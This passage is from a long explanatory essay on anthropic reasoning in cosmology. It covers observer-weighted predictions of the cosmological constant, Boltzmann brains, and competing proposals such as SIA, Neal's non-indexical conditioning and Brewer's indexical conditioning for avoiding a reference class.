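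By this calculation, 90 per cent of astronomers across all universes should measure a Λ between 0.02 and 3.7 times the average measured value. How our own value compares with that average depends on how large a galaxy observers need. If the bright inner part of a galaxy like the Milky Way is enough, our Λ was between 1 and 4 per cent of the average on the evidence at the time, which straddles the lower limit of the range. If observers need a small group of galaxies, it was between 3 and 15 per cent, which is inside the range. Martel and colleagues concluded that a value like ours was reasonably likely. They deserve some credit, because the evidence for a positive Λ was still inconclusive when they wrote.

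Bousso and colleagues find that our Λ is further below the median if smaller galaxies can contain observers. If galaxies of 10 million solar masses are large enough, our Λ is nearly 1,000 times smaller than the median. If observers need heavy elements, which the smallest galaxies may not retain, the minimum is about a billion solar masses and our Λ is still more than 100 times smaller. If observers need a galaxy as large as ours, our Λ is only 22 times smaller, but they see no good reason to require that.

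Sorini and colleagues use stars instead of galaxies. They calculate that up to 27 per cent of ordinary matter eventually turns into stars. This share is highest when Λ is between 0.01 and 1 times our value, so our universe is about as good at making stars as any in their model. But the share falls slowly as Λ increases, and is still about 5 per cent at 100 times our value. Since there are about 99 times as many universes with Λ between 1 and 100 times our value as below our value, most observers should measure a much larger Λ than we do. The median observed value is 539 times ours, and the chance of observing a value as small as ours is only 0.5 per cent. *Do anthropic arguments really work?* (2022) likewise warns that the universes best at making stars may not produce the most observers.

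Sorini and colleagues conclude that either this kind of reasoning is invalid or other constants also vary between universes. A third possibility is that stars are a poor stand-in for observers.

### The most observations a civilisation could make

Starkman and Trotta, in *Why anthropic reasoning cannot predict Lambda*, count observations instead of observers. A value of Λ that allows more measurements, they reason, will be measured more often. They estimate the largest number of observations a civilisation could make in the entire lifetime of its universe:

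1. A civilisation can use only the energy in matter that it can reach before the accelerating expansion carries that matter away. A larger Λ leaves less within reach.
2. Each observation uses some energy, and the minimum is proportional to the temperature. Observations are therefore cheaper in a colder universe.
3. A universe with a positive Λ never cools below a certain temperature, called the de Sitter temperature, which is proportional to √Λ. A refrigerator doesn't help, because running it costs more energy than it saves.
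4. To make as many observations as possible, a civilisation should store its energy until the universe has cooled to this temperature. The maximum number is then the energy collected divided by the energy each observation costs.

When Λ is well below our value, making it 100 times smaller lets a civilisation reach about 10 times as much matter and cuts the energy needed for each observation to a tenth. The civilisation can then make 100 times as many observations, so the weight of a universe is proportional to 1/Λ. Combined with the flat prior, this makes every factor of ten in Λ equally likely, however small Λ gets. Above our value, the number of observations falls much faster than 1/Λ as Λ increases.

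Someone has to choose a smallest possible Λ, or the total probability would be infinite. Starkman and Trotta use 10^−377 times our value, which is roughly what they would expect if string theory allows 10^500 kinds of universe. Nearly all the probability then lies far below us. The chance of a Λ at least as large as ours depends on when observers arise:

| When observers arise | Chance of a Λ at least as large as ours |
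|---|---|
| A tenth of the universe's present age | 5 in 10,000 |
| The present age | 9 in a million |
| Ten times the present age | 4 in a trillion |

Late observers do worst because, in universes with a large Λ, the expansion has already carried most of the matter out of reach.

These probabilities depend heavily on the smallest value of Λ allowed. If no universe had a Λ below a thousandth of ours, the same formulas would give a probability of about 0.6 per cent for observers who arise when we did. Our Λ would still be surprisingly large for those observers, whereas it is surprisingly small if we count stars.

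The calculation also assumes that civilisations are too rare to compete for energy. If they are common, Starkman and Trotta expect them to waste much of it on wars that nobody can model. One could also ask why a civilisation would keep measuring the same number. Starkman and Trotta reply that looking it up or telling one's children also counts as an observation, but they accept that measuring it once and stopping would be just as reasonable.

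A better reason to doubt this stand-in is that it mostly counts observations very unlike ours. In our universe, a civilisation following the plan would wait until space had cooled from 2.7 degrees above absolute zero to about 10^−29 degrees. We measured Λ without waiting, so by this count we would be very unusual observers whatever its value. Starkman and Trotta don't claim their weighting is right, only that it is no worse than counting galaxies. Even if it is somewhat worse, they have shown how much the usual prediction depends on leaving out the far future.

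*Limitations of anthropic predictions for the cosmological constant Λ* (2008) allows observers at any epoch and reaches a still more extreme prediction, that Λ should be exactly zero. This contradicts the astronomical evidence. The paper argues that earlier predictions worked only because they considered just the observers in the present-day universe.

### Entropy in place of observers

Bousso and colleagues try to avoid defining observers. Any observer must use energy and give off waste heat, which increases entropy, a measure of disorder. They therefore assume that the number of observations is proportional to the entropy that matter produces. *Curvature Constraints from the Causal Entropic Principle* (2009) presents this as a way to avoid complicated assumptions about observers.

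Bousso and colleagues count only the entropy produced inside a "causal diamond", the largest region that a single observer could both affect and receive signals from. Each universe in the theories they consider is infinitely large, so without such a limit, any universe with observers would have infinitely many. Others avoid this problem by counting observers per baryon (a proton or neutron), but Bousso and colleagues doubt that "baryon" has a clear meaning in universes with different physics.

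Most of the entropy comes from dust, which absorbs starlight and re-emits each visible photon as more than 100 infrared photons. A universe without heavy elements would have no dust, so the method would give it about 100 times less weight, even though no part of the method refers to life or chemistry.

If matter produced entropy at a constant rate, the total would be proportional to 1/Λ, because a smaller Λ gives a larger diamond. This is the same weighting as Starkman and Trotta's, with no preferred value. But entropy production peaked when the universe was 2 to 3.5 billion years old and has been falling as stars burn out. Making Λ much smaller than its observed value therefore enlarges the diamond without a proportional increase in entropy. The most likely values of Λ make the diamond widest at about the time of the peak.

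Bousso and colleagues predict a median cosmological constant of 5.6 × 10^−123 using one history of star formation and 2.1 × 10^−123 using another, in units based on the constants of nature. The observed value is 1.25 × 10^−123.

| Stand-in for observers | Source | Our Λ compared with the median |
|---|---|---|
| Matter in galaxies of at least 10^7 solar masses | Bousso and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 times smaller |
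| Matter in galaxies of at least 10^12 solar masses | Bousso and colleagues | 22 times smaller |
| Stars | Sorini and colleagues | 539 times smaller |
| Entropy in a causal diamond | Bousso and colleagues | 1.7 or 4.5 times smaller |
| Most observations possible | Starkman and Trotta | About 10^188 times larger |

The entropy prediction is by far the closest, but this supports entropy as a stand-in for observers less than it appears to. Bousso and colleagues say they could have kept the causal diamond and estimated the number of observers in a more traditional way without changing the result much. Most of the prediction's accuracy therefore comes from the diamond, which restricts the region where observers are counted but doesn't define what counts as an observer.

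The method also requires some judgement about observers. The horizon at the edge of the visible universe has entropy, and including its growth would enormously increase the total. Bousso and colleagues leave it out partly because they can't see what it has to do with observers. This is sensible, but it means they accept entropy as a stand-in only where it seems relevant to life.

*Effects of Inhomogeneity on the Causal Entropic prediction of Lambda* (2009) adds that matter is spread unevenly in real universes, so each one contains many different causal diamonds, and we can no longer simply ignore entropy produced in the far future. It warns that a different stand-in for observers, or a different way of assigning probabilities, can easily turn a likely value into an exponentially unlikely one.

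### Thousands of definitions of habitability

These calculations use a fixed stand-in for observers to test whether our universe is typical. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (Sandora, 2025) instead assumes that many universes exist and examines which conditions for life would make ours typical. It considers six quantities other than Λ, such as the strength of gravity and the density of galaxies, along with three features of our surroundings, such as the mass of the Sun.

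The possible conditions include photosynthesis, a temperate orbit, a large moon, and a supply of organic material from asteroids. One condition, like the causal diamond method, uses a form of entropy production, which Sandora estimates from the number of photons that reach a planet. Sandora tested 34,074 combinations of conditions and recorded the lowest of the nine probabilities for each. The median was 7 in a million. Only 14 per cent of combinations had a lowest probability above 0.01, and 1.4 per cent had one above 0.1.

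A small change to a definition can change the predicted probability a lot. One combination of conditions requires a suitable ratio of carbon to oxygen and photosynthesis that uses a narrow range of light, and it counts observers in proportion to the photons received. After allowing for differences in star formation, Sandora found that the probability of gravity as weak as ours was about 0.01. Adding the asteroid condition raised it to 0.19.

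A score below 0.1 shouldn't count heavily against a combination. The score is the lowest of nine probabilities, and if the nine were independent, even the correct combination would score below 0.1 more often than not. The low median is harder to attribute to chance.

With about 480 combinations above 0.1, someone could also defend the multiverse hypothesis by picking a convenient definition of habitability. Sandora answers that astronomers will eventually find out which conditions life needs. The first paper in the series, also called *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019), says that finding the predicted conditions would be strong evidence for the multiverse. That would be a real test, but it requires evidence about life on many other planets and would not settle which living things are observers.

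### Brains that form by chance

The far future causes a different problem if observers can arise without evolving. In a universe with a positive Λ, space eventually empties but keeps the tiny de Sitter temperature. Random motion at that temperature might very occasionally assemble particles into a working brain with false memories. Physicists call such brains Boltzmann brains, after Ludwig Boltzmann, who suggested in the 1890s that our world might be a rare fluctuation in a universe otherwise in equilibrium. Arthur Eddington later pointed out that small fluctuations are far more common than large ones, so most observers in such a universe would have nothing like our galaxy around them.

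*Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll, 2017) compares two universes. Universe A lasts about as long as ours has so far, while universe B lasts about e^(10^122) seconds. Each contains between 10^11 and 10^124 ordinary observers. Boltzmann brains form at a rate of about e^(−10^66), which is so small that the choice of units makes no difference. Universe A will almost certainly never contain one, but universe B will contain about e^(10^122) of them.

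If Boltzmann brains are in your reference class, being an ordinary observer is practically certain in universe A and has a probability of about e^(−10^122) in universe B. SSA then rules out universe B, whatever its other merits. SIA would cancel this evidence, as it did in the doomsday argument. If Boltzmann brains aren't in the class, being an ordinary observer doesn't favor either universe. Including them could lead SSA to rule out the standard model of cosmology, because it resembles universe B if Λ stays constant forever.

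The exact definition of a brain hardly matters. Carroll estimates the exponent by dividing a brain's mass by the temperature, so a brain a billion times heavier would form at a rate of about e^(−10^75), still far above the rate required in universe B. *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (2026) uses the same point. It limits the length of each cycle in a repeating universe so that ordinary observers outnumber Boltzmann brains, and calls the number of ordinary observers "essentially irrelevant".

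Requiring observers to be alive doesn't help much. A lone brain in space fails most definitions of life, since it doesn't maintain itself or belong to an evolving population. But whole people and planets would also form by chance in universe B. By Carroll's formula, something as heavy as the Solar System would appear at a rate of about e^(−10^99), so living observers that formed by chance would also outnumber ordinary ones. To exclude them all, we would have to define observers by their history, for example by requiring that they descend from the Big Bang.

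Universe B might not produce Boltzmann brains. Carroll and two colleagues have argued that nothing happens in the final state of empty space, because its quantum state doesn't change with time. Carroll describes this argument as controversial. Empty space might also decay into another form before any brains appear, but the decay would have to outpace the expansion.

### A theory that undermines its own evidence

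According to Carroll, universe B contains not only Boltzmann brains but also vast numbers of people who formed by chance with bodies, surroundings and memories exactly like yours. Having a body and seeing a world around you therefore doesn't show that you didn't form by chance. Checking that the stars are still there doesn't help, because most people in universe B who remember checking would have formed a moment ago with that memory.

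So Carroll doesn't claim to have evidence that we are ordinary observers. The argument is that nobody could have good reason to believe in universe B:

1. We believe in a theory such as universe B because of astronomical observations and the laws of physics we have worked out from them.
2. If the theory is true, almost everyone with our memories formed by chance.
3. In that case, our memories of those observations and laws are probably false.
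4. We then have no reason to believe the theory.

Carroll calls such a theory "cognitively unstable". It could be true, but we could never be justified in believing it, so he recommends giving it a prior probability of zero or very close to it.

Unlike the standard argument, this one doesn't assume that we are typical of all observers. James Hartle and Mark Srednicki reject that assumption, and Carroll shares their worry. Its second and third steps need a weaker assumption, that you should think of yourself as a random draw from the observers who have exactly your memories and experiences. This is hard to deny, because you can't work out which of them you are from anything you know.

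The argument is a good reason not to believe that we are Boltzmann brains, but a less convincing reason to reject every theory that predicts large numbers of them, because a theory can be true even if its truth would prevent us from knowing it. Carroll accepts this and defends rejecting such theories partly on pragmatic grounds.

Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees that these theories are cognitively unstable but thinks ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to rule them out. One could argue, for instance, that most brains formed by chance would have jumbled experiences, so an orderly experience like ours is evidence against a universe full of such brains. But this argument treats our experience as a random draw from all experiences, which is the assumption Carroll wants to avoid. *Realism about the external world* (2026) points out that the probability of being a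 Boltzmann brain, unlike a probability in quantum theory, doesn't correspond to any claim that different people could test by experiment.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* rejects the idea that Boltzmann brains count against a cosmological theory. It argues that even in a universe without Boltzmann brains, someone with no initial preference among patterns would have to conclude that they were probably one, because orderly experiences are a tiny share of all possible experiences. Someone who gives more weight to simple patterns, as AIXI does, would expect the world to continue in an orderly way, even if they knew their universe was full of Boltzmann brains. On this view, we can keep universe B and still trust our memories. But our trust then rests on a prior preference for simplicity, and what counts as simple depends on the choice of reference machine.

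## Proposals to reason without choosing a reference class

Adopting the self-indication assumption (SIA) is the most direct way to avoid choosing a reference class, because it makes the choice irrelevant. SIA also cancels the doomsday argument, the case against life near red dwarfs, and the evidence against Boltzmann brains.

### How SIA removes the class

Suppose that hypothesis H implies N observers in your reference class, of whom n have exactly your evidence. SIA multiplies the prior probability of H by N. SSA then gives you a chance of n/N of being one of the n. Together,

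P(H | your evidence) ∝ P(H) × N × n/N = P(H) × n.

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Radford Neal (2006) proves that any two reference classes give the same answer, whatever their sizes, as long as both include everyone who has your evidence. So if two hypotheses agree about the number of humans and disagree only about whether ants are conscious, being human favours neither.

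The value of n still depends on the definition of an observer. Suppose that, under one hypothesis, a computer will run a million exact simulations of your present experience. Then n is 1,000,001 if a simulation can have evidence, and 1 if it can't.

The drawback of SIA is that it strongly favours universes with more observers. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* retells Bostrom's story of physicists planning an experiment to decide between two equally plausible theories. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because SIA already makes the second theory a trillion times more likely. If the experiment supported the smaller universe and had only a one in a million chance of being wrong, the philosopher would still favour the larger universe by about a million to one.

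In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum accepts the philosopher's conclusion, provided that the theories were about equally likely before anyone considered the number of observers. A theory with a tiny prior probability could remain less likely despite its larger population. But a low prior doesn't help with infinite universes, because SIA makes any universe with infinitely many observers infinitely more likely than any with finitely many. Tomasik adds in *Anthropics without Reference Classes* that, under SIA, a still larger infinity would always be more likely.

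In *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, Burock (2025) compares the philosopher's problem with one about wolves. A forest contains either a pack of 5 or a pack of 10, and someone has promised to show you a wolf. You learn nothing about the size of the pack from seeing the wolf. But if both packs are in the forest and you spot a wolf at random, it is twice as likely to come from the larger one. Burock argues that SIA applies the second calculation to universes, although only one of the two universes exists.

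The comparison depends on the promise. If you came across a wolf by chance, when you could easily have seen none, the sighting would favour the larger pack by about 2 to 1, even though there was only one pack. So the dispute over SIA is partly about whether you were certain to exist if anyone did.

### Neal's full non-indexical conditioning

Neal rejects SSA and SIA as ad hoc. Bostrom compared choosing a reference class to choosing a prior. Neal replies that a prior expresses beliefs about the world, while the choice of a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement, so it shouldn't influence what we believe about the facts.

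Neal's alternative avoids the need for a reference class by conditioning on everything you remember, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher. You use only the fact that someone with all those memories exists, and ignore the "indexical" fact that you are that person.

An example shows why the irrelevant memories matter. An experimenter recruits between 1 and 20 people, with each number equally likely, and asks each person to toss a coin three times alone. You take part and get heads, tails, tails. If you use only the fact that somebody got that sequence, the probability of 20 participants rises from 5 to 6.9 per cent. Neal thinks this is wrong, because the particular sequence shouldn't matter and your being recruited should matter more than this.

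Your evidence also includes your other memories. Each participant has a tiny chance, ε, of having exactly your characteristics, so the chance that one of n participants has them and gets your sequence is almost exactly nε/8. The probability that there are n participants is therefore n/210, which is 9.5 per cent for 20 participants and 0.5 per cent for one.

The same reasoning applies to universes. If a universe contains N beings who each have a chance ε of having your memories, the probability that at least one does is

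1 − (1 − ε)^N ≈ Nε

when Nε is small. Neal's method therefore favours populous universes about as much as SSA and SIA do together.

Neal defends this result by imagining that each of the 10 beings like you has a companion of another kind. There are 10 beings of that other kind on hypothesis A and 990 on hypothesis B. You and your companion have exchanged all your information, so you ought to agree. But if each of you uses SSA with only your own kind in the reference class, you disagree. Everyone of your kind has a companion on either hypothesis, so you give A and B equal odds. Your companion was certain to be paired on A but had only a 10 in 990 chance on B, and so favours A by 99 to 1.

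If you each include both kinds in your reference class, you agree on odds of 50 to 1 for A. If you both add SIA, you agree on even odds, whichever class each of you uses. This is a good argument against narrow classes for anyone who rejects SIA, but it doesn't show that even odds are better than 50 to 1.

Neal thinks the presumptuous philosopher is right when two theories predict a universe of the same size and differ only in the density of observers. When the predicted sizes differ, he thinks no clear conclusion follows.

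The method gives no way to choose between theories in which the universe is so large that it would probably contain someone with your memories. Neal restricts the method to smaller universes and warns against trusting thought experiments that make fantastic assumptions. This restriction is reasonable for the doomsday argument, but many theories that cosmologists want to test describe infinite universes.

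The blog post *Anthropics* points out that exact copies cause a further problem for Neal's method, because someone who uses it can expect their own probabilities to change in a known direction. Suppose there is either one copy of you or two, with equal probability, and each copy tosses a coin. Whatever result you see, the chance that at least one copy would see it was 1/2 with one copy and 3/4 with two, so the probability of two copies rises from 50 to 60 per cent. After ten tosses it is about 67 per cent. You knew before the first toss that it would rise, so it is hard to justify starting at 50. *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* finds the same fault in SIA and a different one in SSA, which lets people make decisions that change the probability of past events.

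### Testing the class like a theory

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, object to the random draw itself. They imagine a theory that predicts a large population of intelligent beings, "Jovians", in the atmosphere of Jupiter. If the theory starts with even odds and implies that over 99 per cent of the solar system's intelligent beings are Jovians, SSA reduces its probability to less than 1 per cent because we are human, without any observation of Jupiter.

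Hartle and Srednicki call it the "selection fallacy" to reason as if we had been selected at random from humans and Jovians. We have evidence that we exist, but none that such a selection took place. If it had, they say, each human author would count as a separate draw, so a paper with two authors would have far stronger evidence against Jovians than a paper with one. They would judge a theory only by how well it predicts our data, which include the number of humans but not the number of Jovians.

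*Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007) replies by keeping Jovians in the class and using SIA to cancel the evidence against them, though it concedes that SIA is controversial. In another reply, *Typicality Defended* (2007), Page argues that a theory's probabilities for all possible observations must add up to 1. A theory that gives most of the total to Jovian observations has less left for human ones, so it does worse when we observe that we are human. This makes the random draw seem to follow from the ordinary rules of probability, but it assumes that human and Jovian observations are mutually exclusive, whereas Hartle and Srednicki would say that both can occur.

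Their own approach has to define "us" instead of "observer". They ask how likely we were to measure a temperature of about 3 degrees above absolute zero for the radiation left over from the Big Bang. If having made that measurement is part of what "us" means, we couldn't have found anything else. If "us" means any object under 200 kg, the question is about what a rock might have experienced. Most physicists would choose a definition in between, and the answer depends on which one.

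In a very large universe there may be many copies of us with the same data, so predicting what we will see next requires an assumption about which copy we are. Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, propose testing such assumptions along with physical theories. They call each pairing of a theory and an assumption a "framework", give it a prior probability, and update that probability with Bayes' rule.

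Their example is a universe that goes through many cycles, each either red or blue. Suppose there are 100 cycles, all of which almost certainly contain observers. Under one theory every cycle is red, and under the other only 10 are. We see that our cycle is red. The table gives the probability of that observation under each framework.

| Theory | We are typical of all observers | We are typical of observers who see red |
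|---|---|---|
| All 100 cycles are red | 1 | 1 |
| Only 10 cycles are red | 0.1 | 1 |

If the four frameworks start out equally likely, the probability of the all-red theory rises from 50 per cent to about 65, and so does that of the narrow class. The narrow class's rise is a weakness of the method, because this class, like Bostrom's class of black-bearded people, fits your data perfectly on either theory, and a wider class can at best fit them equally well. Srednicki and Hartle admit that the narrow class wins "trivially" here, though they also want frameworks to predict new data. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (2015) applies their method to theories of many universes and finds that assuming we are typical doesn't always give the best result.

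### Friederich's background information rule

The philosopher Simon Friederich argues in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology* that the assumption of typicality can't be tested. More tosses would reveal a coin's real bias, but there is no true probability distribution over who you are, except the trivial one in which you are certain to be yourself.

In Bostrom's dungeon, 90 cells are blue and 10 are red. A prisoner starts by assuming that she is equally likely to be in any of them, then learns that her cell is blue. Srednicki and Hartle's method would adjust her confidence in the equal-chances assumption but could never reduce it to zero, so she would still give some credence to an assumption that puts her chance of being in a red cell at 10 per cent. Friederich thinks she should just rule out the red cells and divide the probability equally among the blue ones.

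Friederich's own rule is to include in the reference class exactly those observers you could be, given your background information and the theory in question. Your actual information identifies you as one particular human, so Jovians are outside the class, and being human is no evidence against them.

To treat being human as evidence, you would have to set aside your knowledge that you are human, and it is unclear what else you would have to forget. Friederich asks whether someone who doesn't know if they are human or Jovian should still know the results from human particle accelerators. It is also unclear how plausible the Jovian theory would seem to someone who knew so little.

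Cosmologists can't avoid this difficulty, because anyone who wants to explain the measured value of Λ must first reason as if they didn't know it. Friederich says there is probably no single best way to decide what to leave out, but he suggests choosing so that you can work out who you could be and justify the prior probabilities. The rule determines the reference class once the background information is fixed, but choosing what to leave out allows about as much freedom as choosing the class did.

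### Sampling physics, or giving up the probabilities

Tomasik thinks the problem of choosing a reference class starts with the word "observer". Physics has no dividing line between observers and everything else, so any cut-off is arbitrary. Tomasik asks whether a program that prints a fact about itself, or a pair of mirrors facing each other, would count as an observer.

Tomasik's first suggestion is to treat what you perceive as a random sample of physical stuff. In a toy version, each world is a string of digits, and you see three consecutive digits, 111. On one hypothesis the worlds are 01001, 10000 and 1010011101, where 1 of the 14 runs of three digits is 111. On another they are 11111, 10111 and 110100111, where 5 of the 13 runs are 111. Your observation favours the second hypothesis by about 5.4 to 1, and the calculation doesn't require counting observers. The doomsday argument fails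 on this approach, because the amount of physical stuff is the same whether or not humans die out.

This method penalises theories for empty space instead of population. Suppose two theories predict the same living things, but one adds enough lifeless space to make the universe 10^100 times larger. The method favours the smaller universe by 10^100 to 1. It would also favour a universe that eventually collapses over one that expands forever, almost regardless of what astronomers found. Anyone using the method must also decide whether to measure stuff by volume, mass or computation, which is much like choosing a stand-in for observers.

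In a 2015 update, Tomasik called most of this reasoning partly confused. He proposed thinking of yourself as all your copies at once, and asking what they should do rather than which one you are. Suppose a coin with a 3/4 chance of heads creates one copy of you on heads and two on tails. All copies make the same guess about the result, and each gains one unit of benefit if correct. Guessing heads gains 0.75 units in total on average, and guessing tails gains 2 × 0.25, or 0.5, so you should guess heads.

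SIA gives the same advice, because it lowers the probability of heads only to 60 per cent. But if you use SIA and also count the benefit to both copies, tails appears to gain 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 units, against 0.6 for heads, so you make the worse choice. Tomasik concludes that we can do without SIA and add up the effects of our copies' actions instead.

This approach works for decisions but doesn't determine what to believe. It also leaves some uncertainty about who you are. If 100 computers run one mind and 2 run another, and neither mind can tell which it is, Tomasik doesn't know how to divide the probability between them.

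*Against Self-Location* (2024) argues that there is no rationally compelling way to assign probabilities to which observer you are, and that nobody should settle questions in physics using such probabilities alone. By that standard, a philosopher who used SSA to argue for a small universe would be as presumptuous as the philosopher in Bostrom's thought experiment. The paper leaves open whether other kinds of probability could support some of the same arguments.

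### Full indexical conditioning

Brewer and colleagues keep the reference class but hold that any sufficiently large one will do. Their method adds a selection step to Neal's. The evidence is that a particular reasoner, Alice, exists with all her memories, and that she is the one selected from the class:

likelihood = P(Alice exists) × P(Alice is selected, given that she exists).

They don't think anyone literally selected her. They imagine a professor writing a program to analyse its user's memories. If the universe contains N observers, the professor can't predict which of them will be the user.

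The selection step avoids the presumptuous philosopher problem. Suppose Alice wants to know the chance that life arises on a suitable planet, and initially considers every order of magnitude equally likely. Neal's method would make her 99.9 per cent sure, from her existence alone, that the chance is above 1 in 1,000. With the selection step, she learns only that the universe was reasonably likely to produce at least one observer. If there are a million suitable planets, the chance that a given planet produces observers is probably not far below one in a million.

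In their main example, Alice was born in Wales but has spent her whole life in a jail cell. She has read about countries and never learned how many people live in them. Each Welsh person has a tiny chance, ε, of having exactly Alice's characteristics. If the class consists of everyone in Wales and the USA, the likelihood is

(N_Wales × ε) × 1/(N_Wales + N_USA) ∝ f,

where f is the Welsh share of the two populations combined. If Alice considered every value of f from 0 to 1 equally likely, she started with a probability of 1/2 that Wales was the larger country. Multiplying by f gives a probability density of 2f, so the probability that f exceeds 1/2 is now 1 − (1/2)², or 3/4.

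She is wrong. Someone born in Monaco, which has about 4 millionths of the world's population, could likewise conclude that Monaco was probably larger than the USA. Brewer and colleagues reply that any statistical method misleads people who happen to get unusual data. They also accept the doomsday argument's factor of 1/N and its reverse, by which someone who learned that she was the last human would have some evidence that few people had lived before her.

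Now widen the class to everyone in the United Kingdom and North America. The selection factor becomes 1/(N_UK + N_NA), which seems to change the answer. But the Welsh share of this larger population is a product of two other shares:

Welsh share of the total = (share of the total in Wales or the USA) × f.

If Alice's beliefs about the two shares are independent, the first doesn't affect what she learns about f, and the probability that Wales is larger is still 3/4. She could also split the Welsh share into the UK's share of the total and the Welsh share of the UK, and learn something about each. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the reference class seemed to matter only because people stated their hypotheses as population sizes instead of proportions. They give intuitive arguments for this and leave a formal theory for later.

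The same approach helps with Hartle and Srednicki's objection about two human authors. Brewer and colleagues point out that if Alice meets Bob in Wales, he is probably Welsh too, so his birthplace adds much less evidence than a second independent sample would. Two physicists who write a paper together are even less independent, since a human was very unlikely to have a Jovian co-author.

### How large is large enough?

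The reference class must include at least everyone the question is about. If Alice wants to know what share of the UK is Welsh, she has to include the whole UK. If she includes only herself, she is certain to be selected, and the method becomes Neal's, which gives more weight to populous universes.

Widening the class further can still change the answer if the prior links the shares. An example is adding microbes to the class in the earlier case of 10 beings like you and either 10 or 990 others.

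| Who is in the class | What A and B agree about | Evidence for A |
|---|---|---|
| Your kind only | The number of your kind | None |
| Your kind and the others | The number of your kind | 50 to 1 |
| Both kinds and the microbes | There are a million microbes | 1.001 to 1 |
| Both kinds and the microbes | Microbes are the same share of the class | 50 to 1 |

In the last row the two shares are independent, and the microbes make no difference, as Brewer and colleagues say. In the third row the number of microbes is fixed, so adding them almost cancels the evidence, as adding the other mammals did in the doomsday argument. The third row's assumption is more natural if we have counted a million microbes, since discovering more of the others wouldn't create more microbes.

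Brewer and colleagues say that linked priors are normal in applications of their method, so they can't treat the third row as an oddity. Their claim therefore isn't true of every large class.

Their method also still lets someone infer from being human which creatures are conscious. They accept that being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans are a large share of all conscious beings, and that solipsism fits this evidence best. But the strength of the evidence depends on the prior. If every human share from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at first, the probability that humans are the majority rises from 50 to 75 per cent, as it did for Wales. If the only options are that all humans and no other creatures are conscious, or that all humans and all ants are, the same evidence favours the first option by about 2.5 million to one.

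According to Brewer and colleagues, we can reason about life in the universe without knowing whether dogs, ants or language models are conscious. This is right for questions about planets with microbes. But someone who asks what share of conscious beings orbit red dwarfs needs to know which beings count as conscious before assigning a prior to that share. Moving the disputed definition from the reference class into the question partly answers Neal's complaint that a choice of class has nothing to do with facts, because beliefs about how many microbes there are can be checked, although nobody yet has a way to check whether an ant counts as conscious.
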